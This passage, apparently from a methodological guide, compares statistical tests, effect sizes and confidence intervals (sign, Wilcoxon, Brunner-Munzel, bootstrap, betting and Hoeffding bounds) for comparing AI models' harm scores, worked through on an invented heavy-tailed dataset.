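$$p = 2 \times \frac{\binom{20}{0} + \binom{20}{1}}{2^{20}} = \frac{42}{1{,}048{,}576} = 0.00004$$

On pass/fail scores, the sign test is the same as McNemar's exact test. Heavy tails don't affect it, because it uses only which model scored higher on each item, so a difference of 90 counts no more than a difference of 7.

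The Wilcoxon signed-rank test lies between these two. It ranks the differences by absolute size and adds up the ranks of the positive ones. The nineteen 4s share ranks 1 to 19, so each gets the average rank of 10, and the 84 gets rank 20. The positive ranks total 20 and the negative ones 190. The positive total is 20 or less if the 84 is negative and at most two of the 4s are positive (191 combinations of signs), or if the 84 is positive and none of the 4s are (one combination). Doubling these 192 combinations for a two-sided test gives 384/1,048,576, or p = 0.0004.

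This test has the same null hypothesis as the sign-flip test, symmetry around zero, but it limits the influence of an extreme difference to the highest rank. It is mainly sensitive to whether the sum of two randomly chosen differences is more often negative than positive. Transforming the scores can change the result, because it can change how the differences rank by size.

Yuen's test compares trimmed means, which are averages that leave out a fixed share of the highest and lowest values. Charette and Boudreault (2025), in *Improving Sensitivity in A/B Tests*, give the formulas for two groups. The version for paired differences removes $g$ values from each end, keeps $h = n - 2g$, and computes

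$$t = \frac{\bar d_t}{\sqrt{\dfrac{(n-1)\,s_w^2}{h(h-1)}}}$$

with $h - 1$ degrees of freedom. Here $\bar d_t$ is the trimmed mean and $s_w^2$ is the winsorized variance, which is the variance after replacing each removed value with the nearest value that remains. The null hypothesis is that the population's trimmed mean difference is zero.

Trimming 20% from each end of the twenty differences removes the four lowest and four highest values and leaves twelve copies of −4, so the winsorized variance is zero and the test has no defined result. If the ordinary differences varied a little, with six at −5, seven at −4 and six at −3, the trimmed mean would be −3.9 with a standard error of 0.31, and p would be below one in a million. The paired t-test would still give p = 0.93. An evaluator who deleted the eight trimmed values and ran an ordinary t-test on the other twelve would get a standard error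 of 0.19, which is too small because that test doesn't account for the removal of the most extreme values.

| Test | Null hypothesis | p-value on the 20 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Paired t | The mean difference is zero | 0.93 |
| Sign-flip test on the mean | The differences are symmetric around zero | 1.0 |
| Wilcoxon signed-rank | The differences are symmetric around zero | 0.0004 |
| Sign test | Each model is equally likely to score lower | 0.00004 |
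| Yuen, 20% trimming | The trimmed mean difference is zero | Undefined |

The first two tests concern total harm over many prompts, which A's one bad response dominates. The Wilcoxon and sign tests mostly reflect typical prompts, where A is consistently better. An evaluator could truthfully report both that A scores lower on most prompts and that the data don't show which model has the lower expected harm score.

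### Tests for models that answer different prompts

Suppose the same forty scores came from two separate random sets of twenty prompts. Welch's t-test has the null hypothesis that the two means are equal. It computes

$$t = \frac{\bar x_A - \bar x_B}{\sqrt{v_A + v_B}}, \qquad v_A = \frac{s_A^2}{n_A},\quad v_B = \frac{s_B^2}{n_B}$$

and uses $(v_A+v_B)^2 / \left[v_A^2/(n_A-1) + v_B^2/(n_B-1)\right]$ degrees of freedom. Unlike the original two-sample t-test, it doesn't assume that the models' scores vary equally. B's scores don't vary at all, so the standard error is again 4.4 and p is again 0.93. Welch's test needs both averages to be close to normally distributed. Charette and Boudreault, who worked on online experiments at the company Shopify, report cases where a million observations weren't enough for that.

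The Mann-Whitney test compares every score of one model with every score of the other. Its statistic amounts to the share of pairs in which A's score is lower, with ties counting as half:

$$\hat\theta = \frac{(\text{pairs with A lower}) + \tfrac12(\text{ties})}{n_A n_B} = \frac{19 \times 20}{400} = 0.95$$

There are about 138 billion ways to divide the forty scores into two groups of twenty, and only 42 give a result this lopsided, so the exact p-value is about $3 \times 10^{-10}$.

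Rank tests keep their false positive rate close to the intended level on heavy-tailed scores when the two distributions are identical. In simulations in *Beyond Basic A/B testing* (2025), with samples of 50 from the same heavy-tailed distribution, the Mann-Whitney test rejected the null hypothesis 5.4% of the time, close to the intended 5%. The t-test rejected it only 0.15% of the time. A t-test that rejects this rarely will also miss many real differences.

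The Mann-Whitney test's null hypothesis is also that the two distributions are identical. The test can therefore reject because one model's scores vary more than the other's, though people often read a rejection as evidence that one model tends to score lower. Suppose model C always scores very close to 50, while model D scores near 0 on half of the prompts and near 100 on the other half. Neither tends to score lower, but with 20 prompts each, the test would reject about 12% of the time.

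The Brunner-Munzel test has the null hypothesis that neither model tends to score lower, $\theta = 1/2$, and allows the distributions to differ in other ways. Oku (2026), in *Revisiting the Brunner-Munzel test from the viewpoint of local linear approximation*, compares its relation to the Mann-Whitney test with that of Welch's test to the original t-test. For each of A's scores, the evaluator finds the share of B's scores that are lower, and takes the variance $u_A$ of these shares. Doing the same for B's scores gives $u_B$, and

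$$W = \frac{\hat\theta - 1/2}{\sqrt{u_A/n_A + u_B/n_B}}$$

follows approximately a t distribution with degrees of freedom of Welch's form. The test would reject about 4% of the time for models C and D.

On the twenty-prompt data, $W = 0.45/0.05 = 9$, which gives a p-value of about $3 \times 10^{-8}$. This is much too small. B always scores 6, so the only uncertainty is how often A scores below 6. A did so on 19 of the 20 prompts, for which the sign test gives a p-value of 0.00004. Oku notes that the Brunner-Munzel test becomes inaccurate at strict significance levels such as 0.005. The newer C² test improves the variance estimate and multiplies $W$ by $2\sqrt{\hat\theta(1-\hat\theta)}$, which reduces extreme values. It gives a more believable p-value of 0.00009, but its inventors recommend it only for groups of at least 15. With fewer than 10 scores in either group, the usual advice is to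 use a permutation version of the Brunner-Munzel test.

None of these rank tests compares medians. With more than two models, the pairwise values of $\theta$ may not fit any single ranking. In Oku's example, three groups have the scores (1, 6, 8), (2, 4, 9) and (3, 5, 7). The first group scores lower than the second in five of nine pairs, and the same is true of the second against the third and the third against the first.

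The value of $\theta$ can also differ from the share of prompts on which A scores lower. If A scores 1, 2 and 3 on three prompts and B scores 2, 3 and 1 on the same prompts, A scores lower on two of them. But both models have the same set of scores, so $\hat\theta$ is 1/2. Evaluators with paired data should therefore use a paired test if their claim is about which model does better on the same prompt.

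### Exchangeability and the studentized permutation test

A permutation test is exact only if the observations are exchangeable under the null hypothesis, which means that shuffling them doesn't change their joint distribution. Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025) state this assumption in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*. They sample many answers to an original prompt and to an altered one, and measure how similar the answers are. They then repeatedly shuffle the answers and recompute the similarities. Shuffling the similarity scores directly would be wrong, because each answer appears in many scores, which makes the scores correlated.

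If the prompts come in clusters, the sign-flip test should flip all the differences in a cluster together.

A more surprising problem affects models tested on separate prompts. Shuffling the labels and recomputing the difference in means gives an exact test of whether the two distributions are identical. As a test of equal means, it can fail badly. Under equal means, the true variance of the difference and the variance that shuffling produces are, in large samples,

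$$\text{true: } \frac{\sigma_A^2}{n_A} + \frac{\sigma_B^2}{n_B} \qquad\qquad \text{shuffled: } \frac{\sigma_A^2}{n_B} + \frac{\sigma_B^2}{n_A}$$

Shuffling the labels in effect swaps the two sample sizes. Suppose A answers 20 prompts and its scores have a standard deviation of 20, while B answers 200 and its scores have a standard deviation of 5. When the labels are shuffled, most of A's highly variable scores land in the larger group, where they average out. The shuffled differences therefore have a standard deviation of only 1.8, while the true standard error is 4.5. By the normal approximation, the test rejects 43% of the time even though the means are equal. If the sample sizes were swapped, it would almost never reject and would have very little power.

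Chung and Romano (2013), in *Exact and asymptotically robust permutation tests*, warn that these false positives can also lead us to misjudge which mean is higher. If A's true mean were very slightly lower than B's, we would wrongly conclude that A is more harmful in about half of the rejections.

The two variances are equal if the models have equal variances or answer equal numbers of prompts. Using equal numbers is therefore cheap protection. The more general remedy is to studentize the difference, which means dividing it by its standard error:

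$$S = \frac{\bar x_A - \bar x_B}{\sqrt{s_A^2/n_A + s_B^2/n_B}}$$

In a studentized permutation test, the evaluator recomputes both the difference and its standard error after every shuffle. Arnold Janssen proved in 1997 that this works for means, and Chung and Romano extended the result to medians and many other quantities. The test is exact when the two distributions are identical. When only the means are equal, its false positive rate approaches 5% as the samples grow, provided the variances are finite.

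The studentized test's guarantee holds only as the samples grow, so the test can be unreliable in small samples. Chung and Romano simulated a one-sided test of medians on two normal distributions with different variances. With groups of 13 and 21, the studentized test rejected a true null hypothesis 14.6% of the time, hardly better than the 15.2% without studentizing. With 401 in each group, the rates were 5.3% with studentizing and 22.5% without. The standard error of a median is hard to estimate, so a test of means would probably do better on normal data.

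Rare failures cause an even larger error. Suppose A scores 90 on 5% of the prompt population and 2 on the rest, for a mean of 6.4, and B always scores 6.4. In the 36% of samples of 20 that contain no failure, every test of the mean described here would show A as significantly safer. Studentizing doesn't help, because the standard error is computed from the same sample, which contains no failures.

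### Why a permutation p-value is never zero

With 100 prompts there are too many sign combinations to try them all, so software usually draws a random subset. If $b$ of $m$ random permutations give a result at least as extreme as the real one, the obvious p-value is $b/m$. Phipson and Smyth (2010), in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*, show that this is too small. The real arrangement of labels is itself one of the possible permutations, so the evaluator should count it:

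$$p = \frac{b+1}{m+1}$$

Under the null hypothesis, the real result is equally likely to have any rank among the $m+1$ results. The chance that no random permutation gives a more extreme result is therefore $1/(m+1)$, so reporting a p-value of zero would falsely reject the null hypothesis that often. If the software can draw the same permutation twice, the formula is slightly conservative but still valid.

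The correction hardly matters for one test at the 5% level, where using $b/m$ with 1,000 permutations raises the false positive rate from 5% to 5.1%. It matters much more when an evaluator compares many models. Twenty models form 190 pairs, so allowing for the number of tests lowers the threshold to 0.05/190, or about 0.00026. The smallest valid p-value with 1,000 permutations is about 0.001, so no pair could be significant, and the evaluator would need at least 3,799 permutations to reach the threshold. With $b/m$, a pair with a p-value of zero would count as significant. If all the models were identical and the pairs were independent, the chance of at least one such false positive would be 17%.

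*Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) uses the corrected formula with 10,000 draws, but one of its tests builds the null distribution incorrectly. To compare two ways of prompting a model, it swaps the two conditions on randomly chosen examples, which suits the paired design. To test whether a correlation differs from zero, however, it shuffles the data only once and draws 10,000 bootstrap samples from the result. This centres the null distribution on whatever correlation remained after the shuffle. Reshuffling the data for each draw would centre it on zero.

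### Effect sizes that match the tests

The simplest effect size for a test of means is the mean difference in score units. It is usually the best choice when readers understand the scale. Cohen's d divides it by a standard deviation so that people can compare results from different scales:

$$d = \frac{\bar x_A - \bar x_B}{s_p}, \qquad s_p = \sqrt{\frac{(n_A-1)s_A^2 + (n_B-1)s_B^2}{n_A+n_B-2}}$$

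Hedges' $g$ corrects $d$ for a slight upward bias in small samples by multiplying it by $1 - 3/(4(n_A+n_B)-9)$. This reduces $d$ by about 4% with 10 scores per model, and by less than 2% with 25. For paired data, some evaluators divide by the standard deviation of the differences instead. That can give a very different number, so they should report which version they use.

One extreme score can make a model worse and still shrink $d$, because it also raises the standard deviation in the denominator. Suppose A averages 10 and B averages 6 on 20 prompts, both with a standard deviation of 2. Then $d = 4/2 = 2$, a huge effect. If one of A's scores changes from 10 to 90, A's average rises to 14, which doubles the mean difference to 8. But A's standard deviation rises to 18 and the pooled standard deviation to 12.8. As a result, $d$ falls to 0.62, and someone who saw only $d$ would think the models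 had become more alike.

The effect size for the Mann-Whitney and Brunner-Munzel tests is $\theta$, often called the probability of superiority. Cliff's delta, $\delta = P(X_A < X_B) - P(X_A > X_B) = 2\theta - 1$, rescales $\theta$ to run from −1 to 1. An extreme score changes both only slightly. The effect size for the Wilcoxon signed-rank test is the Hodges-Lehmann estimate, which is the median of the averages of all pairs of differences, including each difference paired with itself.

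| Tests | Matching effect size | Value on the 20-prompt data |
|---|---|---|
| Paired t, sign-flip, Welch | Mean difference | 0.4 points, favouring B |
| Paired t, sign-flip, Welch | Cohen's d, pooled | 0.03, favouring B |
| Sign test | Share of prompts with the lower score | 95%, favouring A |
| Wilcoxon signed-rank | Hodges-Lehmann estimate | 4 points, favouring A |
| Yuen | Trimmed difference | 4 points, favouring A |
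| Mann-Whitney, Brunner-Munzel | Probability of superiority | 0.95, favouring A |
| Mann-Whitney, Brunner-Munzel | Cliff's delta | 0.90, favouring A |

Each of these needs an interval. The simplest 95% interval for the probability of superiority is $\hat\theta$ plus or minus about two standard errors, but here it runs from 0.85 to 1.05, and a probability can't exceed 1. The formulas Oku gives for the C² test always produce an interval between 0 and 1, which here runs from 0.76 to 0.99.

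For pass/fail scores, the effect size can be a risk difference or a risk ratio. If two models fail 4% and 12% of the time, the risk difference is 8 percentage points and the risk ratio is 3. The difference shows how many extra failures to expect, but the ratio can sound alarming when both rates are tiny. The ratio is also imprecise when failures are few. With 2 failures in 50 against 6 in 50, its approximate 95% interval runs from 0.6 to 14. If the safer model never fails, the ratio has no finite value.

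Cohen's h compares rates after a transformation that gives them nearly the same sampling variance:

$$h = 2\arcsin\sqrt{p_B} - 2\arcsin\sqrt{p_A}$$

Cohen's $h$ is 0.30 for failure rates of 4% and 12% but only 0.16 for 50% and 58%, because a gap of 8 points is easier to detect near zero. This makes $h$ useful for planning sample sizes, but less useful for describing harm, since both gaps mean 8 extra failures per hundred requests.

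### A multi-agent study with small cells

Fukui (2026), in *Alignment as Iatrogenesis*, used permutation tests with Hedges' g to study how safety instructions affect groups of AI agents. The paper describes four studies with 1,584 simulations, running each combination of experimental conditions 10 to 25 times. In each run, ten agents with invented personalities lived in a residential facility where an authority figure became increasingly coercive. Fukui varied how many agents had instructions to refuse to take part in harm and to protect vulnerable people. An index of "collective pathology" added the standardized rates of private monologue and sexual content, then subtracted that of protective language. Software measured all three by counting keywords.

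The first study had 15 runs in each cell. In English, giving all ten agents the instructions lowered the index compared with giving them to none (g = −1.84, 95% interval −3.24 to −1.06). In Japanese, it raised the index (g = 0.77, 95% interval 0.06 to 1.92, p = 0.038). The paper's abstract reports p < 0.0001 for the English result, meaning that none of the 10,000 random permutations produced a difference as large.

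Much of the design is sound. The agents had no memory between runs, so Fukui could treat each run as one observation instead of counting 150 separate utterances. The standard deviations differed (1.64 and 2.17 in the two Japanese cells, 1.58 and 0.98 in the English ones), but the cells were of equal size, so this should distort ordinary permutation tests only slightly. Welch's test on the published Japanese averages gives p = 0.039, almost the same result.

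The evidence for a reversal in Japanese is weaker than the evidence for the English effect. The interval for the reversal ranges from almost no effect to a very large one. The first study was exploratory, and the reversal was unexpected. None of the four hypotheses from a pilot was supported. A later study with three model families found the English effect in general, but the Japanese reversal depended on the model.

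The index is also hard to interpret. Fukui writes that the first study standardized scores within each combination of language and condition. That would make every combination's average zero, so the published averages must come from some other standardization. Hedges' g can't show whether a one-unit change in the index means the same amount of harm in both languages, even though it makes the languages look comparable.

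### The dispute over trimming and ranks

Many statisticians recommend trimmed means or ranks for heavy-tailed data because these methods can greatly increase power. *ANCOVA* (2015) reports that, in simulations of a related regression method, using 20% trimmed means instead of ordinary means lowered power slightly on normal data, from 0.43 to 0.38, but nearly doubled it on data from a heavier-tailed distribution, from 0.25 to 0.48.

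That heavier-tailed distribution was symmetric, so its mean and trimmed mean were equal and trimming didn't change the estimand. But harm scores usually have a tail on one side only. *Empirical Likelihood-Based ANOVA for Trimmed Means* points out that each way of trimming implies a different null hypothesis, and that researchers should choose based on their subject matter.

Charette and Boudreault accept that trimming might lead a company to adopt a change that its most valuable customers dislike. They still defend trimming, because tests that include the tails are usually so insensitive that the company would learn nothing from them. This argument is good for a web shop that wants to know how a typical customer reacts, but much weaker for a safety evaluation, where a few severe failures may be the main reason for testing.

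Suppose A scored 90 on four of the twenty prompts instead of one. Its average would be 19.6, more than three times B's. Its 20% trimmed mean would still be 2, because trimming would remove all four of those scores. A would also still score lower than B on most prompts, with p = 0.012 on the sign test. Both results would be correct, but someone could easily use either to present a dangerous model as the safer one.

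Tests of the mean don't solve the problem either, since the paired t-test would give p = 0.11 for those four failures and wouldn't show that A is worse. Ranks are also legitimate for rubric scores whose steps may be unequal. Sladekova and Field (2025), in *Robust statistical methods and the credibility movement of psychological science*, suggest registering robust methods in advance as a sensitivity analysis. That would limit an evaluator's freedom to pick whichever p-value between 0.00004 and 1.0 supports the conclusion they prefer.

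If the claim is about expected harm, the evaluator should report the mean difference and its interval as the main result and label any rank or trimmed test as an addition. If the claim is about severe failures, the evaluator should count them directly. One of A's twenty scores was above 50 and none of B's were, which gives 95% Wilson intervals of 1% to 24% for A's failure rate and 0% to 16% for B's. Twenty prompts can't show which model fails severely more often, even if a test of typical prompts gives a smaller p-value.

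## Bootstrap and other confidence intervals for a mean harm score

For the invented data set of twenty prompts, the paired t interval for the mean difference between models A and B ran from −8.8 to 9.6 points. That interval assumes that the average difference is roughly normally distributed, which is implausible when one of the twenty differences is extreme. Many evaluators instead use the bootstrap, which can allow for skewed scores but not for severe failures that the sample missed. Intervals that use the highest possible score can allow for those failures too, but they are usually much wider.

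### The paired bootstrap step by step

To bootstrap a paired comparison, an evaluator takes these steps:

1. Compute the difference $d_i = x_{A,i} - x_{B,i}$ for each of the $n$ prompts.
2. Draw $n$ prompts at random with replacement, so that some prompts appear several times and others not at all.
3. Average the differences in this resample.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 thousands of times, and use the spread of the averages as an estimate of sampling error.

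Drawing each model's scores separately would lose the benefit of pairing. If the prompts come in clusters, the evaluator should draw whole clusters.

In the twenty-prompt data, nineteen differences are −4 and one is 84. The average of a resample therefore depends only on how many copies of the severe prompt it contains. Each draw picks that prompt with probability 1/20, so we can calculate the bootstrap results by hand.

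| Copies of the severe prompt | Share of resamples | Average difference |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36% | −4.0 |
| 1 | 38% | 0.4 |
| 2 | 19% | 4.8 |
| 3 | 6% | 9.2 |
| 4 or more | 1.6% | 13.6 or more |

The percentile interval runs from the 2.5th to the 97.5th percentile of these averages, which is −4.0 to 9.2 here. Like the t interval, it includes zero.

Drawing more resamples makes the percentiles more stable but adds no information about the models. Hesterberg (2014), in *What Teachers Should Know about the Bootstrap*, recommends 10,000 resamples when accuracy matters and considers 1,000 enough for a rough answer.

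### What the different bootstrap intervals correct

The percentile interval is too narrow in small samples. The standard deviation of the resampled averages is slightly too small, by a factor of $\sqrt{(n-1)/n}$. The method also ignores the error in the estimated standard deviation, which the t interval allows for by using 2.09 standard errors instead of 1.96 when $n$ is 20. Hesterberg calculates that even with normal data, the percentile interval misses the true mean on each side about 3.6% of the time with 20 observations and 4.8% with 10, instead of 2.5%. He argues against the common view that the bootstrap is a method for small samples.

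An "expanded" percentile interval compensates by using more extreme percentiles, the 1.59th and 98.41st for 20 observations. On the twenty-prompt data, the 98.41st percentile falls almost exactly on the boundary between 9.2 and 13.6, so the interval's upper end could change from one run of the software to the next.

Skewness causes a larger error that shrinks more slowly as the sample grows. When a sample contains one huge positive difference, the interval should extend further to the right, toward that difference, even though we might want to discount it. This is because samples that miss the extreme values have both a low average and a small standard error. The percentile interval makes only about a third of this correction.

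The BCa interval (bias-corrected and accelerated) corrects for skewness by choosing different percentiles. Its lower end is the percentile

$$\Phi\left(z_0 + \frac{z_0 - 1.96}{1 - a(z_0 - 1.96)}\right)$$

and its upper end uses +1.96 in place of −1.96. Here $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function. The bias correction $z_0$ is the normal value below which the same share of a normal distribution lies as the share of resampled averages below the original average. The acceleration $a$ measures skewness:

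$$a = \frac{\sum (d_i - \bar d)^3}{6\left[\sum (d_i - \bar d)^2\right]^{3/2}}$$

For the twenty prompts, $a$ is 0.154. The value of $z_0$ is ambiguous because 38% of the resampled averages equal the original average of 0.4. If the software ignores these ties, the interval runs from −4.0 to 9.2. If it counts half of them as lower than the original average, the interval runs from −4.0 to 18.0. BCa also does not correct the narrowness of the percentile interval.

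The studentized interval, or bootstrap t, estimates how the t statistic varies instead of assuming Student's t distribution. For each resample, the evaluator computes

$$t^* = \frac{\bar d^* - \bar d}{SE^*}$$

where $SE^*$ is the standard error within that resample. If $q_{0.025}$ and $q_{0.975}$ are percentiles of these values, the interval runs from $\bar d - q_{0.975}\,SE$ to $\bar d - q_{0.025}\,SE$. The upper percentile gives the lower end and vice versa.

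On the twenty-prompt data, the 36% of resamples without the severe prompt have a standard error of zero, so $t^*$ is minus infinity and the interval has no upper end. If the software silently dropped those resamples, the upper end would be 0.4. If the ordinary differences varied a little, the upper end would be finite but still above 100, the largest difference the scale allows.

| Interval | What it corrects | A minus B on the 20 prompts |
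|---|---|---|
| Paired t | Error in the standard deviation | −8.8 to 9.6 |
| Percentile | About a third of the skewness | −4.0 to 9.2 |
| Reverse percentile | Bias, but it makes skewness worse | −8.4 to 4.8 |
| BCa | Bias and skewness | −4.0 to 9.2 or 18.0 |
| Studentized | Bias, skewness and error in the standard deviation | −5.0 to infinity |
| Skewness-adjusted t | Skewness and error in the standard deviation | −2.7 to 15.7 |

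The reverse percentile interval, which some software calls "basic", is the mirror image of the percentile interval around the original average. It leans away from the tail, and Hesterberg advises against using it. The skewness-adjusted t interval needs no resampling. With $\kappa$ equal to the sample skewness divided by $6\sqrt n$, and $t$ the usual critical value, it is

$$\bar d + \frac{s}{\sqrt n}\left[\kappa(1 + 2t^2) \pm t\right]$$

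Hesterberg tested most of these methods on an exponential distribution, which has a skewness of 2. To miss the true mean between 2.25% and 2.75% of the time on each side, the studentized interval needed at least 101 observations, the skewness-adjusted t 220, the percentile interval 2,383 and the ordinary t about 4,800.

The number of prompts needed for the ordinary t interval grows with the square of the skewness. For model A, whose skewness is 4.1, Hesterberg's formula gives about 19,500 prompts, while Cochran's rule gives only 430. Hesterberg's stricter standard seems more appropriate for safety claims, because Cochran's rule allows the interval to miss the true mean more often on one side than the other, which makes an upper limit less reliable.

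The studentized interval is the best of these methods when a sample contains a reasonable number of severe failures. When there is only one, its upper end is infinite, which is impractical but less misleading about the uncertainty than the percentile interval's upper end of 9.2.

### Failures that the sample lacks

If the twenty prompts had not included the severe one, every resample would average −4, because resampling only draws from the observed scores. The percentile interval would then have zero width, as it does for pass/fail scores with no failures.

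By direct calculation, if A's true failure rate is 5% and B always scores 6, the percentile interval covers the true mean difference in 64% of samples of 20, no better than the textbook interval on A's scores alone. Nearly all the misses are samples with no failure, and no other bootstrap interval can cover the true difference in those samples. A smoothed bootstrap, which adds random noise to the resampled values, would widen the interval around −4 but would still produce no differences near 84.

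With 100 prompts, coverage rises to 96%. The interval still lies entirely below the true mean in 3.7% of samples and entirely above it in 0.4%. If only 1% of prompts produce the severe failure, 37% of samples of 100 contain no severe failures, so coverage can't be above 63%. The number of severe failures in the sample is therefore a better guide to whether the bootstrap will work than the number of prompts.

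### Athreya's theorem and smaller resamples

If the scores have infinite variance, the bootstrap of the mean fails however large the sample is, as Krishna Athreya proved in 1987. The few largest values account for a share of the sampling error that doesn't shrink as the sample grows. A new sample from the population would have different largest values, but the bootstrap reuses the same ones. In a large sample, about 37% of resamples omit the largest score, 37% include it once and 18% include it twice. The bootstrap distribution therefore depends on which extreme values are in the data, and it doesn't converge to the true sampling distribution.

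One remedy is to draw only $m$ observations with replacement, where $m$ is much smaller than $n$. Another is subsampling, which draws the $m$ observations without replacement. The largest score then appears in only about $m/n$ of the resamples, so they behave more like new samples. In theory, both remedies require $m$ to grow with $n$ while $m/n$ shrinks to zero.

Both remedies require the evaluator to choose $m$, and the interval can change a lot with that choice. The evaluator also has to scale the spread down to the full sample size. The factor is $\sqrt{m/n}$ when the variance is finite and $(m/n)^{1-1/\alpha}$ when the tail index $\alpha$ is between 1 and 2. Small samples give very poor estimates of $\alpha$, but studentizing removes the need to know the factor. When the variance is finite, both remedies are usually less accurate than the ordinary bootstrap.

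A quarter of the subsamples of five from the twenty prompts include the severe prompt. Those average 13.6 and the rest average −4.0, so after scaling by $\sqrt{5/20}$ the interval runs from −6.2 to 2.6. Like the reverse percentile interval, it extends farther from the sample mean on the side opposite the tail. It would also have zero width if the sample did not include the severe prompt.

Athreya's theorem doesn't apply to scores with a maximum, because their variance is always finite. The ordinary bootstrap works for these scores once the sample is large enough. But when a sample contains only one or two severe failures, the bootstrap goes wrong in much the same way as it does with infinite variance. Smaller resamples don't help, because the data contain too few severe failures.

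Müller (2020) proves in *A More Robust t-Test* that if the variance is finite but the third moment is not, the studentized bootstrap gives no refinement over the normal approximation. Values large enough to dominate the average are so rare that most samples contain none, and resampling those samples underestimates how heavy the tail is.

### Intervals that use the maximum score

No interval for a mean works for every distribution, but a known maximum makes a general guarantee possible. Hoeffding's inequality gives the simplest such interval. For $n$ independent scores between 0 and 1, the 95% interval is

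$$\bar x \pm \sqrt{\frac{\ln 40}{2n}}$$

The 40 comes from allowing a 2.5% chance of error on each side. This interval is valid for every sample size and every distribution on that scale. Its width is the same whether the scores are all identical or evenly split between 0 and 1, so it is very wide for a model that nearly always scores low.

Empirical Bernstein bounds use the sample variance $s^2$ to narrow the interval. *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) gives the version that Andreas Maurer and Massimiliano Pontil published in 2009. With 2.5% error on each side, it is

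$$\bar x \pm \left(\sqrt{\frac{2 s^2 \ln 80}{n}} + \frac{7 \ln 80}{3(n-1)}\right)$$

The last term covers failures that might be missing from the sample, and it is large when $n$ is small. With 50 scores on a scale from 0 to 100, that term alone is 20.9 points, more than Hoeffding's half-width of 19.2. For scores that vary as much as model A's, the empirical Bernstein interval becomes narrower than Hoeffding's only at about 170 prompts.

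Phan, Thomas and Learned-Miller (*Towards Practical Mean Bounds for Small Samples*, 2021) recommend starting instead from a bound that T. W. Anderson published in 1969. Anderson's method finds a band that probably contains the whole distribution of scores, then takes the lowest and highest means that fit inside it. At the usual confidence levels, the resulting interval is never wider than Hoeffding's. Phan and colleagues prove that one version of their bound is never wider than Anderson's, and for pass/fail scores their method can reproduce the Clopper-Pearson bound. Their method needs a simulation, which takes a few seconds for 50 scores.

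### Betting against a proposed mean

Betting intervals are often much narrower. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2020), in *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting*, imagine a gambler who starts with one unit of money and bets against a proposed mean $\mu_0$. Before each score, the gambler chooses a stake $\lambda_i$ using only the earlier scores. The money after $n$ scores is

$$K(\mu_0) = \prod_{i=1}^{n}\left[1 + \lambda_i(x_i - \mu_0)\right]$$

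If $\mu_0$ is the true mean, each factor has an expected value of 1, so no strategy makes money on average. By Ville's inequality, the chance of ever reaching 20 units is then at most 5%. The 95% interval contains every $\mu_0$ against which the gambler has not reached 20 units.

The gambler bets half the money on scores being above $\mu_0$ and half on scores being below it. Either half must grow 40-fold to reach 20 units. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas recommend stakes of $\sqrt{2\ln 40/(n\hat\sigma^2)}$, where $\hat\sigma^2$ is the variance estimated so far. They also cap each stake so that no single score can cost more than a fixed share of the money, such as half.

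Suppose model A scores 2 on 95 of 100 prompts and 90 on the other five, and we test a proposed mean of 14.3. With scores rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the capped stake for betting on lower scores is about 0.58. Each score of 2 then multiplies the money by 1.07, and each score of 90 multiplies it by 0.56. After all 100 scores, the money has grown about 40-fold, so 14.3 is the upper end of the interval.

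An evaluator who uses a betting confidence interval must fix the betting rule before seeing the data, because the stake on a score must not depend on that score. *On the near-optimality of betting confidence sets for bounded means*, a 2023 paper, describes Hoeffding and Bernstein intervals as special cases of betting with less effective strategies.

Because the guarantee holds after every score, an evaluator can stop as soon as the interval is narrow enough. With ordinary intervals, stopping early like this increases the error rate. The guarantee requires each new score to have the same expected value whatever the earlier scores were. Paraphrases of one request violate this, so the evaluator should bet on the average score of each cluster of paraphrases instead. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas also give a version for random samples from a fixed list, which suits someone who runs part of a benchmark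 and wants to estimate the score on all of it.

### Median-of-means and Müller's test

Median-of-means needs a limit on the variance instead of a maximum score. The evaluator splits the scores at random into $k$ groups of $\ell$ scores, averages each group and takes the median of the averages. According to a 2019 survey by Gábor Lugosi and Shahar Mendelson, the result is within $2\sigma/\sqrt{\ell}$ of the true mean with probability at least $1 - e^{-k/8}$ for any distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$.

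Median-of-means needs at least 24 groups for a 95% guarantee. With 100 scores in 25 groups of four, the interval's half-width is one standard deviation of the scores. The method also hides rare failures in samples this small. Five failures can affect at most five of the 25 groups, so the median of the group means is 2.0 even though the ordinary average is 6.4. The guarantee still holds, but reporting only the estimate would make the model look much safer than it is.

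Müller's test makes a stronger assumption about the tails. It assumes that they approximately follow a generalized Pareto distribution, a family that includes power laws and some distributions with a maximum. The test models the eight largest and eight smallest observations with extreme value theory, the mathematics of sample maxima, and treats the average of the rest as normally distributed. The standard version needs at least 50 independent observations or clusters, and a version that models four observations at each end needs 25.

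In Müller's simulations, the test kept its false positive rate much closer to the intended level than existing methods did, and its intervals were only slightly longer for populations with light tails. The test is especially useful for clusters of very different sizes, because a few large clusters can dominate an average even when no single score is extreme. It suits graded scores with a smooth tail better than a sample with five scores of 90 and nothing between 2 and 90. If the sample contains no severe failures, the eight largest scores provide no evidence that such failures exist.

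### The methods compared on 100 scores

The table applies these methods to the 100 scores in the betting example, whose average is 6.4. The last column shows what the upper end would be if all 100 scores were 2. The betting interval uses the cap of one half, with the five failures spread evenly through the test. Median-of-means uses a known standard deviation of 19.2 points. The table omits Müller's test because it requires specially computed tables.

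| Method | Interval with five failures | Upper end with no failures |
|---|---|---|
| Student's t | 2.6 to 10.2 | 2.0 |
| Percentile bootstrap | 2.9 to 10.8 | 2.0 |
| Betting | 2.3 to 14.3 | 8.9 |
| Anderson | 1.7 to 19.5 | 15.1 |
| Hoeffding | 0 to 20.0 | 15.6 |
| Median-of-means | 0 to 21.2 | 21.2 |
| Empirical Bernstein | 0 to 22.4 | 12.3 |

The t and bootstrap intervals are the narrowest, but they have zero width when the sample contains no failures. If 1% of prompts produce a score of 90, the true mean is 2.9, and those zero-width intervals miss it. The other methods' upper limits in the last column are all above 2.9.

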